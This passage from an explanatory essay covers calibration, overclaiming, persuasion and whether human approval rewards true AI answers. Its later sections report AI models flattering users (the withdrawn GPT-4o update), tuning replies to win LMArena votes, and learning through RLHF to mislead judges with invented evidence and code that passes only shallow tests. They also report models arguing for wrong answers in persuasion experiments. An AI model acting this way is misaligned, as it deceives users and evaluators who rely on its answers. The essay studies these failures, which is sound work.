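| Weaker person, harder test | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Stronger person, harder test | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The two people use the same rule and have equally poor insight into their own chances. On the easier test, they are miscalibrated by the same amount in opposite directions, but on the harder one, the stronger person looks perfectly calibrated. A researcher who used only the harder test would conclude that ability improves calibration, although the difference comes entirely from the difficulty of the questions. This effect could partly explain the small correlations between ability and overconfidence among the Air Force recruits.

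One solution is to adjust the difficulty for each person. In Double's task with the dots, the boxes became harder to tell apart after two right answers in a row and easier after a mistake, which kept everyone's success rate about the same. Differences in confidence then can't come from how many answers people got right. Adjusting the difficulty this way is easy with dots but much harder with history questions.

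Difficulty doesn't explain everything in the results of Pallier and colleagues, as this selection from their two studies shows:

| | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits, vocabulary | 41.1% | 63.8% | 22.7 points |
| Recruits, partly erased words | 44.7% | 49.8% | 5.2 points |
| Recruits, Raven's matrices | 75.3% | 88.4% | 13.1 points |
| Students, general knowledge | 58.4% | 68.1% | 9.7 points |
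| Students, line lengths | 76.9% | 63.5% | −13.4 points |

The recruits found the vocabulary test and the partly erased words about equally hard, but their overconfidence was more than four times as great on vocabulary. Success rates were also similar for the Raven's matrices and the line lengths, yet the recruits were overconfident about the matrices and the students were underconfident about the lines. So anyone who calls a person overconfident has to specify the task.

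### Being rational and being wrong

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in "Being Rational and Being Wrong" (2023) that perfectly rational people can be miscalibrated on a particular set of questions. He argues that researchers are therefore often mistaken when they infer that people are irrational from the common finding that people are right about only 60% of the things they are 80% confident in.

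Suppose someone has noticed that the warmer of two cities is farther south in 80% of pairs. Rome is warmer than New York, so this person can reasonably be 80% confident that Rome is farther south, but it is slightly farther north. If a tester makes half the test out of such exceptions, this person will be 80% confident and right only 50% of the time. Pallier and colleagues describe a school of psychologists who attribute much overconfidence to misleading questions like these.

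Dorst argues that rational people should look overconfident on tests that turn out to be hard and underconfident on tests that turn out to be easy, even if the tester isn't trying to trick them. This pattern is the hard-easy effect. The argument is based on when one person should defer to another's confidence. If all a researcher knows is that a rational person is 80% sure of something, the researcher should be 80% sure too, and should expect 80% of such beliefs to be true. But that expectation is no longer reasonable once the researcher knows that most people did badly on the test, which the person taking it didn't know.

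Dorst proposes that researchers first work out how miscalibrated a rational person would be on a given test, then see whether real people do worse. Dorst doesn't conclude that people are rational.

One way to address Dorst's suspicion of selected questions is to choose questions at random from a clearly defined set, such as all pairs of large cities. A 2000 review by Peter Juslin and colleagues found average overconfidence of about 9 percentage points on questions that researchers had selected, but only about 1 point on representative samples, which supports Dorst's suspicion. Forecasting tournaments have a similar advantage, because nobody can pick questions for their surprising answers before the events happen.

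Another reply is that the recruits were overconfident by 13 points on the Raven's matrices, even though Pallier and colleagues say that a well-made reasoning test can't contain misleading questions. Dorst could answer that the recruits had no way of knowing how hard the matrices were. The training experiments offer some support for this answer. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers needed only a single round of feedback to improve, as we would expect if people are overconfident because they don't know how hard a set of questions is. This explanation works less well for chess players, though, because they know from their official ratings how strong they are.

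Dorst's argument is also weaker when a tester compares people who answer the same questions. If two people have the same evidence and one is consistently surer of the wrong answers, the choice of questions can't explain the difference. But two people rarely have the same evidence, and someone who has read more about geography may have a better rule than the one about warm cities.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

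Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change a model's training and compare the versions. The best-known example is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report from March 2023. After pretraining, the gap between the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers and how often those answers were correct averaged less than 1 percentage point. After post-training, which turned the model into a helpful assistant, the gap averaged about 7 points.

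GPT-4 averaged 73.7% across a range of exams before post-training and 74.0% after it, so its knowledge had hardly changed. Yet its calibration became about ten times worse, as one would expect if calibration were a habit.

Post-training probably harmed calibration mostly by distorting the scale of the probabilities. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that they could largely fix a similar problem in their own models with one adjustment, which made all the probabilities less extreme by the same rule. Such an adjustment adds no information about any particular answer, so the models must still have given higher probabilities to the answers that were more likely to be right. These findings concern the probabilities inside a model, and the confidence that a chatbot states in words can be better or worse calibrated.

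### Do more capable models know their limits better?

"Safetywashing", a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, extracted a general capability score from models' results on many benchmarks, much as psychologists extract g, and checked which other measures correlated with it. Brier scores tracked general capability very closely, but calibration error, which doesn't reward accuracy, did not. This difference between the two measures may explain why intelligence seems more strongly linked to calibration in the forecasting tournaments than in the Air Force tests.

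*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 38 kinds of task and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 after each answer. The gap between confidence and success shrank on standard tasks as models got larger, but it stayed large on hard tasks even for the biggest models. This could be the hard-easy effect again, because larger models get more of the standard tasks right, so they are wrong less often when they are confident. Better calibration on those tasks therefore doesn't show that larger models have more insight into their own answers.

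The models also rated how much effort each task had taken and how able they were to do it. These ratings usually predicted errors better than confidence did, especially on hard tasks. Effort was most useful for problems that required reasoning, while confidence and ability worked better for recalling facts. So a model's other ratings can contain useful information about its errors that its stated confidence lacks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that effort was the best calibrated of the ratings, but that is harder to interpret because an effort rating of 4 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of success.

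Some models could use these signs to decide when to decline. On the hard tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, 32.2% of the answers it gave were right. This rose to 35.2% when the instructions told it to consider its confidence first, and to 41.5% when they added effort and ability. Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever declined under any of these instructions, and its accuracy stayed at about 53%, although its ratings did contain information about which answers were wrong. Like the results for models that ignored stated thresholds, this shows that a model can detect a likely error without acting on it.

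### Training with a proper score

Developers can now train calibration directly. In "Beyond Binary Rewards" (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was accuracy minus the Brier score, which gives no credit for deliberately wrong answers.

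The choice of proper scoring rule matters here. Suppose that developers used the logarithmic score instead. With natural logarithms, a calibrated model with a probability p of being right would have an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Suppose a model's reward is 1 point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score of its stated confidence. If the model is 50% likely to be right and says so, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. It would get zero for an answer it knows is wrong, given with 0% confidence. It therefore earns more by answering wrongly on purpose unless it is at least 65% likely to be right. With the Brier score, the expected reward is p², where p is the probability of being right, so the reward always rises with p. The logarithmic score avoids this problem if developers use it to train only the stated confidence, not the choice of answer. In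 "Rewarding Doubt" (2025), Paul Stangel and colleagues used a logarithmic reward to train models' stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. These are the results on questions that require combining facts from several articles:

| | Right | Average gap between confidence and success | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
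| Reward for right answers only | **63.0%** | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Reward with a Brier term | 62.1% | **0.03** | **0.21** |

With the ordinary reward, the model was about as badly calibrated as if it had claimed certainty about every answer. Adding the Brier term removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Calibration also improved on question sets not used in training, though by less.

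Most of this improvement required very little self-knowledge. A model that gets 62.1% of answers right and assigns every answer 62.1% confidence has no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21. It could therefore have achieved about five sixths of the gain, from 0.37 to 0.235, by learning its overall success rate, as the volunteers in 1980 may have done after one round of feedback. Only the remaining sixth required it to distinguish answers that were more likely to be right from those that were less likely.

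A model can become better calibrated without becoming more accurate in two ways. It can lower its confidence across the board, which only requires learning a fact about the test. A tester with an answer key could have made the same correction. The model can also improve its resolution by getting better at recognising its own mistakes, and that ability is much more plausibly part of intelligence. Both changes help users because the model makes fewer confident errors.

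Calibration is easy to train, but that alone doesn't exclude it from intelligence, since people can also learn vocabulary, and vocabulary tests are among the best measures of g. It does mean that a good calibration score on familiar questions may reflect practice, as with the students who learned to repeat 82 digits. To measure ability, a tester would have to use new kinds of question, tell every candidate roughly how hard the questions are, and give credit for resolution. Knowing the difficulty in advance would remove most of the advantage that some candidates get from habitual caution.

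## Whether persuasive people are more intelligent

In the opening example, C persuaded a judge to accept 40 wrong answers. C might be good at inventing plausible explanations, exaggerate freely, or seem sure of everything. Psychologists have studied all three, and only the first seems to be a sign of intelligence.

### Inventing explanations on request

Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence*, tested 1,017 undergraduates in two studies of 483 and 534 people. The students rated how well they knew ten concepts, including real ones such as general relativity and four invented ones ("subjunctive scaling", "declarative fraction", "genetic autonomy" and "neural acceptance"). Some students then had to explain all ten. According to Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence*, their instructions were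 to make something up if necessary and not to worry whether it was true. Other students rated how accurate and satisfying the explanations of the invented concepts seemed.

Students who wrote more convincing explanations also did better on a short vocabulary test and on Raven's matrices. The matrices contain no words, so a large vocabulary can't fully account for the association. But Turpin and colleagues describe the association as modest. If the correlation were 0.2, for example, the more convincing of two people chosen at random would also be the more intelligent about 56% of the time.

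In the second study, the raters also thought the more convincing writers were more intelligent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people rated both persuasiveness and intelligence, and a reader who likes an explanation will probably think well of its author too.

Skill at inventing explanations may not carry over to other kinds of deception. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* describes an experiment in which 55 people each told three stories about their lives, one of them false. The more intelligent participants were no better at hiding which story was false. However, a study of that size has only about a one in three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, so a modest link is still possible.

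The word "signal" in the paper's title comes from economics and biology. As Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Bullshitting as a signal of intelligence* (2021) explains, a signal is informative only if sending it is harder or riskier for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. Bluffers risk getting caught and embarrassed. If intelligent people get caught less often, bluffing is less risky for them, and we would expect them to do it more.

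Students with higher test scores, however, were less likely to claim that they knew the invented concepts, and people's readiness to make such claims was unrelated to how well they could explain the concepts. One of the researchers, Mane Kara-Yakoubian, suggested to Dolan that intelligent people may be better at judging when a bluff will work. They may also be more certain that they have never heard of an invented concept such as "neural acceptance". The students made these claims on a questionnaire, with nobody to impress, so some of the claims were probably honest mistakes.

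If intelligent people bluff better but less often, a convincing bluff in everyday life may be no evidence of intelligence. Suppose 60 out of 100 people in a more intelligent group would bluff convincingly if told to, compared with 40 out of 100 in a less intelligent group. If 30% of the first group and 45% of the second choose to bluff, each group produces 18 convincing bluffs. A tester who wants to measure bluffing skill therefore has to make everyone attempt the same task. Even then, a vocabulary test would measure verbal ability more directly.

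Such a test would also measure only how well people persuade others, not how well they judge other people's arguments. The Oikofuge's *More About Bullshit* reports that the students who claimed to know more of the invented concepts were also more impressed by profound-sounding but meaningless computer-generated sentences. PsyPost's *New study suggests you can bullshit some bullshitters* reports that, in a separate study by Shane Littrell and colleagues, people who often used bullshit to impress others were also more likely to fall for it, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence. A test that gives credit for seeing through bad arguments might therefore rank people quite differently.

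### Claiming to know what doesn't exist

Psychologists call it overclaiming when people say they know something that they don't or couldn't know. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, measured it with a list of 150 names, events, books and ideas, 30 of which they had made up. People rated how familiar they were with each one. The researchers then calculated two scores:

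knowledge = z(H) − z(F)

exaggeration = (z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of real items that a person claims to know, and F is the share of invented ones. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 25% becomes −0.67. The first row of the table uses the average rates from a study of 137 students, counting any claim of familiarity as a claim to know the item. The other two rows describe hypothetical people.

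| | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed | Knowledge | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | 44% | 25% | 0.52 | −0.41 |
| Boaster | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | **0.26** |
| Well-read student | 80% | 25% | **1.52** | 0.08 |

The boaster claims to know 99 of the 150 items and the average student claims to know about 60, but the two are equally good at telling real items from invented ones.

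Among the 137 students, the knowledge score predicted IQ with a standardised coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.17 for exaggeration. Exaggeration predicted narcissism with a coefficient of 0.35, while knowledge was not a significant predictor. Including a few invented items can thus turn people's claims about themselves into a fairly good test. Paulhus and Harms (2004) note that when college students rate their own intelligence, the ratings rarely correlate above 0.25 with their test results.

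The small positive link between exaggeration and IQ seems to conflict with Turpin and colleagues' finding that intelligent students claimed less. The formula may explain the difference, because knowing more real items raises the exaggeration score. The well-read student in the table gets a higher score than the average student despite claiming no more invented items. Turpin and colleagues counted only claims about invented concepts. Neither result suggests that people who claim to know many invented concepts are especially intelligent.

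*Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2023) is a much larger study of overclaiming. It covers 40,550 teenagers in nine English-speaking countries who took part in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The teenagers said how well they knew 16 mathematical concepts, including three that didn't exist: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". Boys overclaimed more than girls in every country, usually by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Teenagers from richer families overclaimed more than those from poorer ones. Teenagers in the United States and Canada overclaimed the most on average, about 0.4 standard deviations more than those in Scotland.

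The quarter of teenagers who overclaimed most were much more confident in their mathematics. About two thirds of them thought they could calculate a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40% of the quarter who overclaimed least. Some of this confidence could have been justified, so Jerrim and colleagues compared teenagers from the same school with similar backgrounds and equal results in mathematics, reading, science and problem solving. Those who overclaimed most still rated their mathematical skill more than 0.4 standard deviations higher.

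The measure is rough because it uses only three invented concepts, and a teenager could easily confuse one of them, "proper number", with "proper fraction". The researchers thought that many in the middle half of the sample might have misread that item, so they compared only the top and bottom quarters. They also checked whether overclaimers were careless, and found almost no correlation (0.01) between overclaiming and the effort the teenagers said they put into the test.

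Overclaiming isn't necessarily dishonest. Jerrim and colleagues cite a study by Stav Atir and colleagues in which people who considered themselves experts on a subject were more likely to overclaim about it, and another study in which overclaiming was unrelated to honesty and humility. They also mention that later studies found a weaker link with narcissism than the original study did. Many overclaimers may be making confident errors rather than bluffing, because they mistake a plausible phrase for one they have met before.

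Overclaiming also depends on what people are trying to achieve. Paulhus and colleagues found that students exaggerated less when they were warned that some items didn't exist. But in another experiment, 76 students given such a warning exaggerated more when asked to make a good impression than when asked to be honest. So if an interviewer gives candidates credit for what they say they know, some of that credit will go to those keenest to impress. Interviewers could ask about a few things that don't exist, or ask candidates to use the knowledge they claim.

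### Manipulative personalities

Research on whether manipulative people are more intelligent usually concerns the "dark triad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people), narcissism (a sense of superiority and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Under the "evil genius" hypothesis, intelligent people are more likely to have these traits, perhaps because they can more easily escape the consequences. Under the "compensatory" hypothesis, less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed in other ways.

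*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples totaling 10,313 people and found no support for either idea. The average correlations between Dark Triad traits and intelligence ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. Machiavellianism's correlation with intelligence was 0.08 among students and −0.04 among other adults, both of which are tiny.

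A later meta-analysis of 143 studies, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reached nearly the same conclusion. The correlation with intelligence was about 0.02 for both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −0.08 for psychopathy. The negative correlation came mainly from the impulsive and criminal aspects of psychopathy, while superficial charm and a tendency to manipulate were unrelated to intelligence.

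These studies mostly measured how inclined people are to manipulate others, not how good they are at it. A person can agree with every statement on a Machiavellianism questionnaire and still lie badly. The results are therefore compatible with a link between intelligence and skill at persuasion, such as the one Turpin and colleagues found. The results still matter for a test that lets candidates choose their own methods, because ruthless candidates may use tactics that others reject. If those tactics work, the score will partly reflect ruthlessness, which is not a sign of intelligence.

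### Deceiving oneself to convince others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively. A liar may give away the truth by hesitating or looking nervous, while someone who sincerely believes a false claim has nothing to hide. If Trivers is right, people should become more overconfident when they have someone to persuade, and their sincere overconfidence should make them more convincing.

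*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested both predictions. In the main experiment, 288 people solved Raven's matrices and were ranked in groups of four. Half then learned they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, who would play employers, that they had done well. Before meeting anyone, all 288 privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two of their group. They were paid for these estimates by a method much like the robot method in Baldiga's experiment, which gave them a reason to be honest.

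| | Expected to persuade someone | Did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 288 people | 62.0% | 57.8% | 4.2 points |
| Follow-up, 400 people | 60.8% | 54.4% | 6.4 points |

The first result is fragile, because it stops being statistically significant if one very pessimistic person is left out, but the larger follow-up makes it more convincing. Exactly half of the people must be in the top two, so a group with no overall bias would average 50%. By that standard, even the people who had no one to persuade were overconfident, and Trivers's theory can't easily account for their overconfidence.

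To test the second prediction, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave the contestants unreliable feedback. Each contestant saw a ball drawn by a computer. It had a 75% chance of being black if the contestant was in the top two, and a 25% chance otherwise. Some people therefore became more confident through luck alone. Each contestant then met four employers and said a single sentence stating the probability that they were in the top two. The employers earned more if they judged the contestants' performance accurately.

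Among contestants who performed equally well, drawing a black ball raised the employers' estimates by 5.7 percentage points. Among contestants who drew the same colour, being in the top two raised the estimates by 3.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The contestants had taken an intelligence test, so the employers were in effect judging intelligence, and confidence from a lucky draw helped a contestant at least as clearly as a good test result did.

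Confidence seems to have worked partly through the contestants' manner, because it still had an effect after the researchers controlled for the probability each contestant stated aloud. The benefit from self-deception was small, however. Each extra point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about a third of a point, so the 4.2 points of extra confidence in the main experiment would raise those estimates by only about 1.3 points.

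In some sessions, the employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, and their estimates then followed the contestants' performance rather than their confidence. But by chance, very few contestants in those sessions drew a misleading ball, so the researchers couldn't properly separate confidence from performance.

In a separate experiment, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that, as predicted, people were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to have to persuade others, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive. When they could look for feedback on their performance, they also searched in ways likely to bring good news.

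In a test that rewards both calibration and persuasion, candidates who know that they will later face a judge may become more overconfident and so less well calibrated. The tester should therefore record their confidence before telling them about the judge.

### Confidence and status

Overconfidence can also win people respect. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) found in six studies that overconfident people gained higher status in their groups, both in brief encounters and over longer periods. They behaved in ways that made them look competent. The paper also argues that wanting status makes people overconfident, and *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026) replicated and extended one of the studies behind that claim. The replication supports a link between wanting status and overconfidence, but it doesn't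 test whether overconfident people gain status.

The original experiments favoured overconfident people, because their groups were unlikely to find out how able they really were. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* reports three further studies in which the groups did find out and still viewed the overconfident members positively. But in a 1998 study by Paulhus, students who thought too highly of themselves made a good impression at the first meeting of a discussion group and a poor one by the seventh. The 137 students who took the overclaiming test also met in small groups over seven weeks, and the other members tended to notice who bragged.

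How people show their confidence may explain some of the difference. In experiments that Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues published in 2019, overconfident people made a better first impression than cautious people. After observers learned how well people had performed, the overconfident people who had stated their confidence in words made a worse impression than the cautious people. Those who had shown it only through their manner still made a better impression, perhaps because they had made no claim that anyone could prove wrong.

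The teenagers who overclaimed about mathematics also reported fitting in better at school, by about 0.2 standard deviations. This is weak evidence that exaggeration makes people popular, because teenagers who claimed to understand subjunctive scaling, a concept that doesn't exist, may also have exaggerated how well they fit in.

A judge who meets each candidate only briefly will probably give some credit for confidence the candidate hasn't earned. Counting this is reasonable in a test of influence, since confident people do influence others. To measure intelligence, the tester should ask candidates for specific claims, check them, and show the judge the results before the judge gives a score.

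## Whether human judges reward true answers

AI companies rely partly on millions of quick human judgments that nobody checks. A score based on approval is sound only if people tend to approve of true answers. Researchers can use AI systems to test this by showing judges many answers and changing one feature at a time, such as the length, the tone or whether the answer is right.

### From votes to a rating

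The best-known ranking based on human preference is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains, a visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one. A formula from chess turns the votes into ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings, and a computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Suppose A is rated 1,450 and B 1,350. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56 of the votes, or 64%. By the same formula, a model that wins 60% of its votes against another should be rated 70 points higher.

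Because ratings depend only on votes, a less accurate model can get a higher rating. Suppose model X answers 80% of questions correctly and model Y answers 60%, and voters check the facts in one comparison out of ten. If a check shows that only one model is right, they vote for that model. Otherwise they vote on style, and 60% prefer Y's. X then wins 41% of the votes, and Y's rating is 60 points higher. Voters would have to check about 70% of the comparisons for X to match Y's rating.

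In 2024, LMArena began publishing a ranking that tries to correct for style. Its formula includes terms for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. If models X and Y each win half the votes, but Y's replies are always longer and the extra length is worth 40 rating points, X's adjusted rating is 40 points higher than Y's. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. The adjustment lowered some small models, such as GPT-4o mini, and raised other models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it can also penalize replies that are longer because they contain more useful information, and it can't detect false claims.

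Developers can tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick had come second on LMArena, but it had entered an experimental version that wrote long, chatty replies full of emoji. The downloadable version later ranked about thirtieth. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised LMArena for letting a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. In its simulations, picking the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. If ten equally popular versions each received 3,000 votes, luck would raise the top score by only about 10 points, so the rest of the gain would have to come from real differences in what voters like. LMArena disputed the simulations and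 defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to measure popularity, but companies that choose models this way will end up with models whose answers win more votes, whether or not those answers are true.

Surge AI, a company that sells human-checked data to AI developers, later reviewed 500 of the votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If its reviewers were right, the voters did about as well as random guessing. But Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid votes are unreliable.

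### Length, confidence and flattery

Votes alone can't show whether people prefer long replies because the replies are better. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people read language models' answers with explanations of different lengths and judged how likely the answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling which were right.

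People also trusted an explanation less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it said "I am somewhat sure", and they trusted a fully confident one most. This was reasonable if the model was more likely to be wrong when it expressed doubt. But people will trust a model more than its accuracy warrants if it sounds sure of everything, much as groups give overconfident people higher status.

Explanations can also make people think they understand a model better than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how a language model would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

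Judges find flattery harder to resist because it is directed at them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues of human ratings that Anthropic had collected for training. Raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to earn high predicted ratings sometimes made it agree with users rather than give true answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version.

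*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured both satisfaction and misleading language. Training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a shopping benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of language that the paper, following Frankfurt, calls bullshit: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. An evaluator who saw only the ratings would have thought the model had improved.

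### Facts that persuade, true or not

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot, and rated their agreement again. The researchers used 19 language models and 707 issues, and told each model to argue for a particular side. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

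The conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. When researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved opinions.

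Telling the model to give people plenty of facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

An AI fact-checker assessed 466,769 factual claims, which can be marked as right or wrong, unlike most political opinions. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but claims from the more persuasive conditions tended to be less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

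The table shows how four changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade best | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | **+3.5** | **−12.5** |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to make up information | −0.7 | −2.5 |

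The persuasion effects in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Telling a model to invent false claims didn't help, though it should have if such claims were especially persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues also found no evidence that more false claims made a conversation more persuasive. False claims therefore look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than the cause of the persuasion.

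That is only mildly reassuring, because it suggests that listeners give credit for facts without checking them. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

### Honest and deceptive advisers

To compare persuasion towards true and false answers directly, researchers need questions with known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-option questions and paid them for right answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the software secretly assigned the persuader to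 argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

| Share of answers right | Honest persuader | Deceptive persuader | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | **82.4%** | **55.1%** | 68.8% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| No persuader | | | 70.2% |

Claude was better than human advisers at both helping and misleading people. The last column shows that someone whose adviser is equally likely to be honest or deceptive would do no better with a human adviser than alone, and slightly worse with Claude. So greater persuasiveness made the adviser's honesty matter more, but did not help people tell whether the adviser was honest.

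Truth had some advantage. On their own, people got 29.8% of the questions wrong. Honest Claude reduced those errors by about two fifths, while deceptive Claude reduced their correct answers by only about a fifth.

Part of Claude's lead may come from words such as "completely" and "totally". Claude used such words more often than the human persuaders did, and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. This is only a correlation, though, and Claude's messages were also about five times as long as the human persuaders' messages. However, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people.

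People can learn to distrust a bad adviser only if they can spot its mistakes. In the quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mainly because people increasingly resisted its wrong answers. Most people knew many of the answers, so they could sometimes tell when Claude was arguing for a false one.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions. In the first experiment, students got only 49% of the two-option questions right on their own, about what they would get by guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. On the last one, the model always argued against the student's first answer. It persuaded the student 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to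 chance.

Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who saw the right answer after each conversation followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, people followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. True answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

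### Training on approval

If judges accept persuasive wrong answers, training a model to please them could make its mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used a common form of training on human feedback, in which the language model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. In one version, the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

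Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people to judge answers about a long passage, and 10 students to judge computer programs. The table shows the share of wrong answers these judges accepted.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | **70.2%** |
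| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, judges' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly any more correct. The reading model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that judges tended to try.

The judges had what they needed to catch these errors, but little time. They could read the passage, but they had only three minutes, and its roughly 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words) take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The programming judges could run the code but had only ten minutes.

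Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported serious problems. They found that the software cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer, and that the reward model didn't see the story at all. The language model had little chance to learn to answer correctly, so it unsurprisingly learned to make its answers sound correct.

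When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and used a newer language model, training on Arena votes raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Accuracy stayed close to chance when they used the newer model but the story was still cut as before, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with human judges.

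In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that cutting texts short is common in such training. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because real judges rarely have time to check long documents. Their point about judges is fair, but the original paper presented the training as standard practice without mentioning these limits.

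The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training on feedback makes models misleading, but it weakens the results about the judges much less. Whatever led the model to argue as it did, people with the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers.

### Adding an opponent

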